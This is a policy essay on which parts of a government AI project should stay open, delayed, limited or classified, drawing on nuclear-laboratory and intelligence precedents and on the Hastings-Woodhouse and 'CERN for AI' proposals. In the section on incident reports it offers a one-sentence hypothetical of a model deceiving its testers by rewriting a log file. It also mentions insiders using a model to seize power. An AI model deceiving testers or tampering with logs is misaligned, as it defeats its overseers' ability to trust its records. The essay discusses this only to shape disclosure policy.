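However, an American law would not stop a foreign laboratory from publishing the same discovery. Such a law could also prevent outside researchers from checking companies' safety claims, and the power might outlast the emergency that justified it. Harry Truman's Korean War emergency proclamation of December 1950 kept patent secrecy orders in force without annual review until March 1979.

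These objections are strongest against a law covering the whole field. A short, court-approved delay in publishing one finding would do much less harm to research, and the government would have a better chance of proving that it was necessary.

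## Which parts of a government AI project could stay open?

A government that ran its own AI project would control the results, so its officials could classify nearly all of them under Executive Order 13526. They would have to decide how much of that power to use, and then design the organisation to match. If everyone works inside the same secure area, a visiting student can't work there, even on an unclassified paper.

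### A default for each part

The table below is a synthesis of the arguments about each part of a project, and no government has adopted it. It uses four defaults:

- Open: the project publishes the material when it is ready.
- Delayed: the project publishes it on a fixed date or after a set event, such as a repair.
- Limited: named outsiders without security clearances may see it if they agree to keep it confidential.
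- Classified: the material is secret under the executive order.

An asterisk marks a contested row, where well-informed people disagree about the default.

| Part | Harm from disclosure | Loss from secrecy | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards | Outsiders can't experiment on the model itself | Classified |
| Training methods* | A rival with enough chips can train a comparable model sooner | Teams repeat each other's work, and fewer people catch mistakes | Open, except for a specific breakthrough that rivals are unlikely to find soon |
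| Training data* | Private or secret documents leak, and rivals copy the mixture | Outsiders can't look for errors or leaked test questions | Limited, with a public description of the sources |
| Computing plans | Rivals estimate a model's size and timing, and saboteurs find the power lines | Congress and local residents can't judge the costs | Delayed, with budget totals open and site layouts classified |
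| Security measures | An intruder can plan a route to the weights | Fewer engineers look for weak points | Classified, with general standards open |
| Dangerous test questions | A question can reveal which step in making a weapon is difficult | Engineers may not learn what their model answered | Classified |
| Test results* | Criminals and rivals learn what the model is good at | Customers and other developers can't judge the danger | Delayed until release or repair |
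| Safety methods* | Some also make models more capable | Other developers build less safe models | Open |
| Incident reports | Attackers learn about unrepaired weaknesses | Other developers have the same accident | Delayed |
| Written rules for the model's behaviour* | Users look for gaps, and an enemy can predict a military model | The public can't tell what the government wants the model to do | Open, except for some military rules |

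Weights are near the secret end partly because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, developers can't recall them after publication. An official who is unsure can keep the weights secret now and publish them later. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping an old government model secret protects little apart from any secret documents in its training data.

The dispute over training methods is mainly about how soon rivals would discover them anyway. Safety methods and test results need finer categories, because a safety method can also make a model more capable, and a test can be public while its questions stay secret. The Tolman Committee sorted the Manhattan Project's finished work in a similar way in 1946, but an AI project would have to sort its results while producing new ones every week.

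A government project could publish the rules for how its models should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do in long documents. A government has even more reason to do so. In her paper on safety features, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project to plan for a few insiders using a very powerful model to seize power. If the rules were public, staff and legislators could compare the model's behaviour with them and notice if it began to favour someone. Publishing the rules wouldn't prove that the model follows them, so it would still need testing. An enemy could also exploit the published limits of a military model. The Pentagon publishes its manual on the law of war but classifies many of its rules of engagement, and a project could divide its own rules the same way.

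### Open and restricted areas on one site

Two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share an open campus in Livermore, California. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes it as a 110-acre "open, unclassified environment", which the laboratories run jointly with the National Nuclear Security Administration. The campus opened in 2011 along the boundaries of the two secure sites. Before then, outsiders had to go through a "formidable and time-consuming" process to use the laboratories, according to Hacienda's *National Laboratories Welcome Business Partnerships*, an article in a local business magazine. Visitors can now work beside laboratory staff for a few hours to several months, on subjects including cyber security and bioscience (Sandia National Laboratories' *Livermore Valley Open Campus (LVOC)*).

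The laboratories are describing their own campus, and they give no figures for its research output or for any leaks. But their accounts do show that a weapons laboratory can run an open area beside a secret one for well over a decade.

An AI project would have to separate its computers as well as its buildings. The open side could run models whose weights are already public on its own cluster, with no connection to the secret computers. But its researchers would then study weaker models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest.

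One remedy would be to let researchers on the open side send in experiments for cleared staff to run on the secret model. The staff would check the results before returning them. Similarly, the Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms and take out only the results that officials have checked. Sending in experiments would be slower than working on the model directly, and would work better for researchers who already know what to measure than for those who are still exploring.

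### Reports with a separate public part

Executive Order 13526 already encourages writers to put classified information in an addendum. This works best when they plan the public part from the start. The Air Force plans for a public report by investigating serious crashes twice. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and keeps its report private so that they will admit mistakes, and a second board writes a report for release.

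A government AI project could probably disclose the causes of many of its accidents while keeping its secrets. The B-2 stealth bomber was one of the most closely guarded aircraft in the world, but when one crashed in Guam in February 2008, a public report appeared within four months. It explained that moisture in the aircraft's sensors had given the flight computers false readings. Similarly, an AI project could report, without revealing how it trained a model, that the model had deceived its testers by rewriting a log file.

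Agreeing on a public version takes much longer when the secret programme's managers have something to lose. In April 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted to release the summary of its report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners. Although the committee had written the summary of about 500 pages separately from the full report of more than 6,700, it argued with the CIA and the White House over deletions for eight months before publishing it. A project's managers should therefore not have the final say on a report about their own mistakes.

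### Review before publication

The open part of a project would still need prepublication review for staff who also know secrets, and the project would have to decide how long reviewers may take. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the CIA's power to review former employees' writing, but held that the agency should answer within 30 days.

The agency struggled to keep to that limit as the work grew. Its reviewers received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,000 in 2014, by which time the agency expected a book-length manuscript to take over a year. Memoirs about spying are harder to review than most scientific papers, since almost every page may mention a secret operation. But the same thing could happen to an AI project that published a lot and employed few reviewers. If authors submit s papers a week and reviewers can clear only c, then after w weeks a new paper must wait for

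Weeks of waiting = w × (s − c) / c

When 12 papers arrive for review each week and reviewers finish 10, a paper submitted at the end of the first year waits more than ten weeks. Setting a deadline won't shorten that queue by itself, so the project must hire enough reviewers and decide what happens when a review is late.

If reviewers miss their deadline, the project could treat the paper as approved. This would protect authors but might release a secret when reviewers are busy. A safer rule would send any paper with an overdue review to a senior official, who would have one more week to classify part of it or release it. Reviewers should be allowed to remove only classified material. Researchers might not join the project if they feared a penalty like the one in *Snepp* for publishing unclassified material.

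### Publication after a delay

In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley sent the *Physical Review* a letter reporting evidence of element 94, later called plutonium. They agreed to delay publication, and the journal printed the letter in 1946 with its original date. The delay kept the result from Germany during the war, and the discoverers still got their credit. Without that assurance of credit, scientists might rush to publish before a competitor does.

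British cryptographers fared worse because nobody had set a date for making their work public. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three academics in the United States independently found the same method and announced it in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in 1997, twenty years after the method had become public.

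Fixed disclosure dates are now common in computer security. Google's Project Zero generally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. Repairs took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline gives makers an obvious reason to hurry, though other things may also have sped up repairs.

An AI project could set the delay by the type of finding. It could usually publish a weakness once it has been repaired, and a training method once rivals have had time to find it themselves. If open models usually catch up within four to six months, a three-year delay would keep a method secret long after it had stopped giving anyone a lead.

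### What the published designs propose

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the United States might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every intellectual field. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. Her paper recommends seven safety features:

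- Technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appears.
- Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, but longer pauses need more senior approval.
- A civilian board of technical experts must approve the training and internal use of the largest models.
- One team audits the safety work, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe.
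- A separate division follows foreign projects and plans for crises, such as the theft of the weights.
- A verification project develops ways to check that countries are keeping to agreements on AI.
- A plan limits how far AI systems may take over the project's own research.

The paper sets no general rule for publishing research. It places the verification project outside the core, with less demanding clearances and possibly foreign partners, because ways of checking a treaty are less sensitive than the models. It also suggests relying on the Defense Department's inspector general, who reports to Congress twice a year. Those reports must become public within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. If the project paused because a model was too dangerous, the paper recommends telling China and, ideally, providing evidence that China could verify. Someone would need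 to prepare in advance a version of that evidence that didn't reveal how to build the model.

Otherwise, Hastings-Woodhouse would mostly bring critics into the project. The board could recruit from independent safety organisations and would have the same access as the contractors to data centres and staff. That would help prevent sponsors from choosing their own critics, but outsiders would still have to trust what the board told them.

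European proposals start from openness. They take their name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory costing €30 to €35 billion over three years. Most research, such as interpretability, would take place in an open lower tier with ordinary security. A secure upper tier would hold models that exceed set risk thresholds, some defensive technology, and a unit that assesses AI risks and warns governments. The laboratory would also protect its improvements in training algorithms.

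The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* applies the tiers to the design of a laboratory. Universities and companies across Europe would do most of the open research, while in-house teams worked on the sensitive programmes. Only the most trusted partners would have access to the most sensitive work. Leaders would assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and let customers use the most dangerous only through its own servers. Secrecy would be the exception, and hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme.

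*Securing Our Digital Future*, a petition for a more open laboratory, calls for making advanced models open source and giving researchers access to the training data. Its plan would therefore release the weights of advanced models, while the think tank would release only those of less dangerous models. Both plans are more open about models than the table above, but the think tank is stricter about training methods, most of which the table puts on the open side. The think tank's placement of interpretability is also a problem, because anyone studying the internals of a model in the vault would have to work there.

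Neither design explains in enough detail how outsiders would check the secret part. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the main obstacle to a "CERN for AI" is the lack of a detailed plan. A related problem, he wrote, is how sceptical third parties could verify that a system is safe without making it less secure. Chatham House adds that an international body studying the safety of the most advanced models would need privileged access to companies' models. A "CERN for AI" could therefore be very open about its own work and still depend on what companies let it see.

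In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) questions the comparison with nuclear weapons behind many of these plans. She argues that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who gives the orders, how safety works, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in the head of an AI company who decides to release a model, although the harm would come later, when other people misuse it. She wants the government to have time to deal with such threats.

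Hastings-Woodhouse's point about concentrated power concerns release, but it applies equally to secrecy, because an official who alone decides what stays secret can also hide the evidence that the decision was wrong. She would require more than a simple majority of her board for irreversible decisions. The same rule would suit publishing weights, which can't be undone.

### Researchers who change sides

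All these arrangements depend on people, who can't forget what they know when they move between secret and open work. A researcher who spends a year with the secret model and then returns to the open side will have new ideas about what is worth trying. Reviewers may not be able to tell whether an idea came from the secret work or from a recent conference. If they block every idea that might have come from the secret work, the best-informed safety researchers will publish the least.

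The reviewers could instead judge the manuscript against the classification guide and ignore its author's history. They would release a paper that contained nothing the guide lists as secret, even if secret work had inspired it. This would let out some hints, because a well-informed author's choice of topic can reveal information. To limit this, the project could keep the few people who know about an unpublished breakthrough from writing about closely related subjects until it is no longer secret.

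The opposite movement, of good researchers from the open side to the secret side, may be a bigger problem. They would want to go where the strongest models are, and the open side could become a place for beginners. The Centre for Future Generations proposes engineers whose job is to keep programmes connected to each other and to outside needs. These engineers could describe problems from the secret side in a form that open researchers could work on, provided someone cleared each description first.

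### Foreign staff

Non-citizens generally can't get American security clearances, so the open part of a project may be the only part where many foreign AI researchers could work. The weapons laboratories' experience shows both the demand for foreign access and its danger. They received nearly 6,000 foreign visitors a year from 1993 to mid-1996, 55% more than in 1986 and 1987 (GAO's *DOE Security* (1996)).

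In 1988, GAO reported major weaknesses in how the Energy Department's laboratories screened visitors. In 1997, it found that the laboratories' counterintelligence programmes had no comprehensive assessment of the threat and no way to measure their success. It also found that the department had not shown "a lasting commitment" to better controls (GAO's *Department of Energy*). These findings show poor management and do not establish how many secrets were stolen, but they suggest that a site with both open and classified work can neglect the boundary between them for years.

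The law has since become stricter. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 bars citizens of China, Russia and some other countries from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless an official grants a waiver. An AI campus at one of these laboratories would therefore need waivers to admit many of the Chinese students in American computer science departments. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests Sandia as a site for the verification project, but the ban would make it awkward to work there with Chinese scientists, whose agreement any treaty would need. A civilian laboratory with no weapons work would be a better site.

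This kind of cooperation has succeeded before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty. Each side let the other bring instruments to these very secret sites but not see the bomb.

### A crisis

A scandal or a theft can lead officials to restrict open work along with classified work. In 1999, allegations that China had obtained nuclear weapons information from the US weapons laboratories made officials worry about laboratory scientists' contacts with foreigners (National Academies, *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*, 1999). Congress temporarily barred visitors to the laboratories from countries it considered sensitive, with exceptions. In May, Alberts, Wulf and Shine warned on behalf of the academies that inappropriate limits on visitors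 could slow scientific progress (*Statement on Scientific Openness and National Security*, 1999). Energy Secretary Bill Richardson argued that foreign cooperation was safe if the classified areas were secure, and that isolated weapons scientists would fall behind their fields (AIP).

The best-known suspect, Wen Ho Lee, was an American citizen who worked in the classified part of Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences, and he spent about nine months in solitary confinement before they accepted a guilty plea to one count of mishandling information. They never proved that he had spied. A ban on visitors would not have stopped him from copying files. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who led a commission on the laboratories after the scandal, worried that badly designed security would provide little protection and could cripple American science (Issues in Science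 and Technology's *Science and Security at Risk*).

The open side did recover when the Livermore campus opened twelve years later, but that is far too long to wait in AI. The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to agree in advance which events would trigger tighter security and what would then change, such as wider clearances and more vetting, because people make these decisions badly under pressure.

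A plan like this should also state how the restrictions end. Hastings-Woodhouse's design has a rule for pauses in training but none for publications, and the same rule would work for secrecy. Any security officer could hold back a paper or close a building for three days, a director could extend that to a month, and only the board could go further. If nobody renewed the order, the open side would reopen. A government under attack might override the rule anyway, but it would at least have to do so openly.

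### Closing the whole project

The Manhattan Project is a simpler model. According to AI Frontiers, the Army housed families at Los Alamos behind fences and controlled their communications. An essay published by the Federation of American Scientists calls secrecy the policy that "touched everything" in the project. Supporters of a closed AI project can point out that a single rule is easier to follow than a table with ten rows, and that a guard who must stop everyone makes fewer mistakes than one who must judge each case. Every visitor and every published paper also gives a foreign intelligence service information it can use. If AI systems soon do most of the research themselves, a lead of a few months might be worth much more than it is now.

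This argument is persuasive for a small team with an unpublished breakthrough, or for the last weeks before a dangerous model's defences are ready. It is much weaker for a whole project lasting years. The Army could hide Los Alamos because few people outside the government knew that a bomb was possible, let alone how to build one. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes that the government started and supervised the atomic project and understood its science, whereas companies have led the development of AI. A government would have to recruit well-known people from those companies and power enormous data centres, so rivals would know about the project from its first month.

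Total secrecy did not keep the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs out of Los Alamos. A fully closed AI project would face the same threat from insiders, and it would have to clear and watch far more people than a partly open one, because it would include those working on harmless subjects. If that work stayed open, security staff could concentrate on the few hundred people with access to the model weights.
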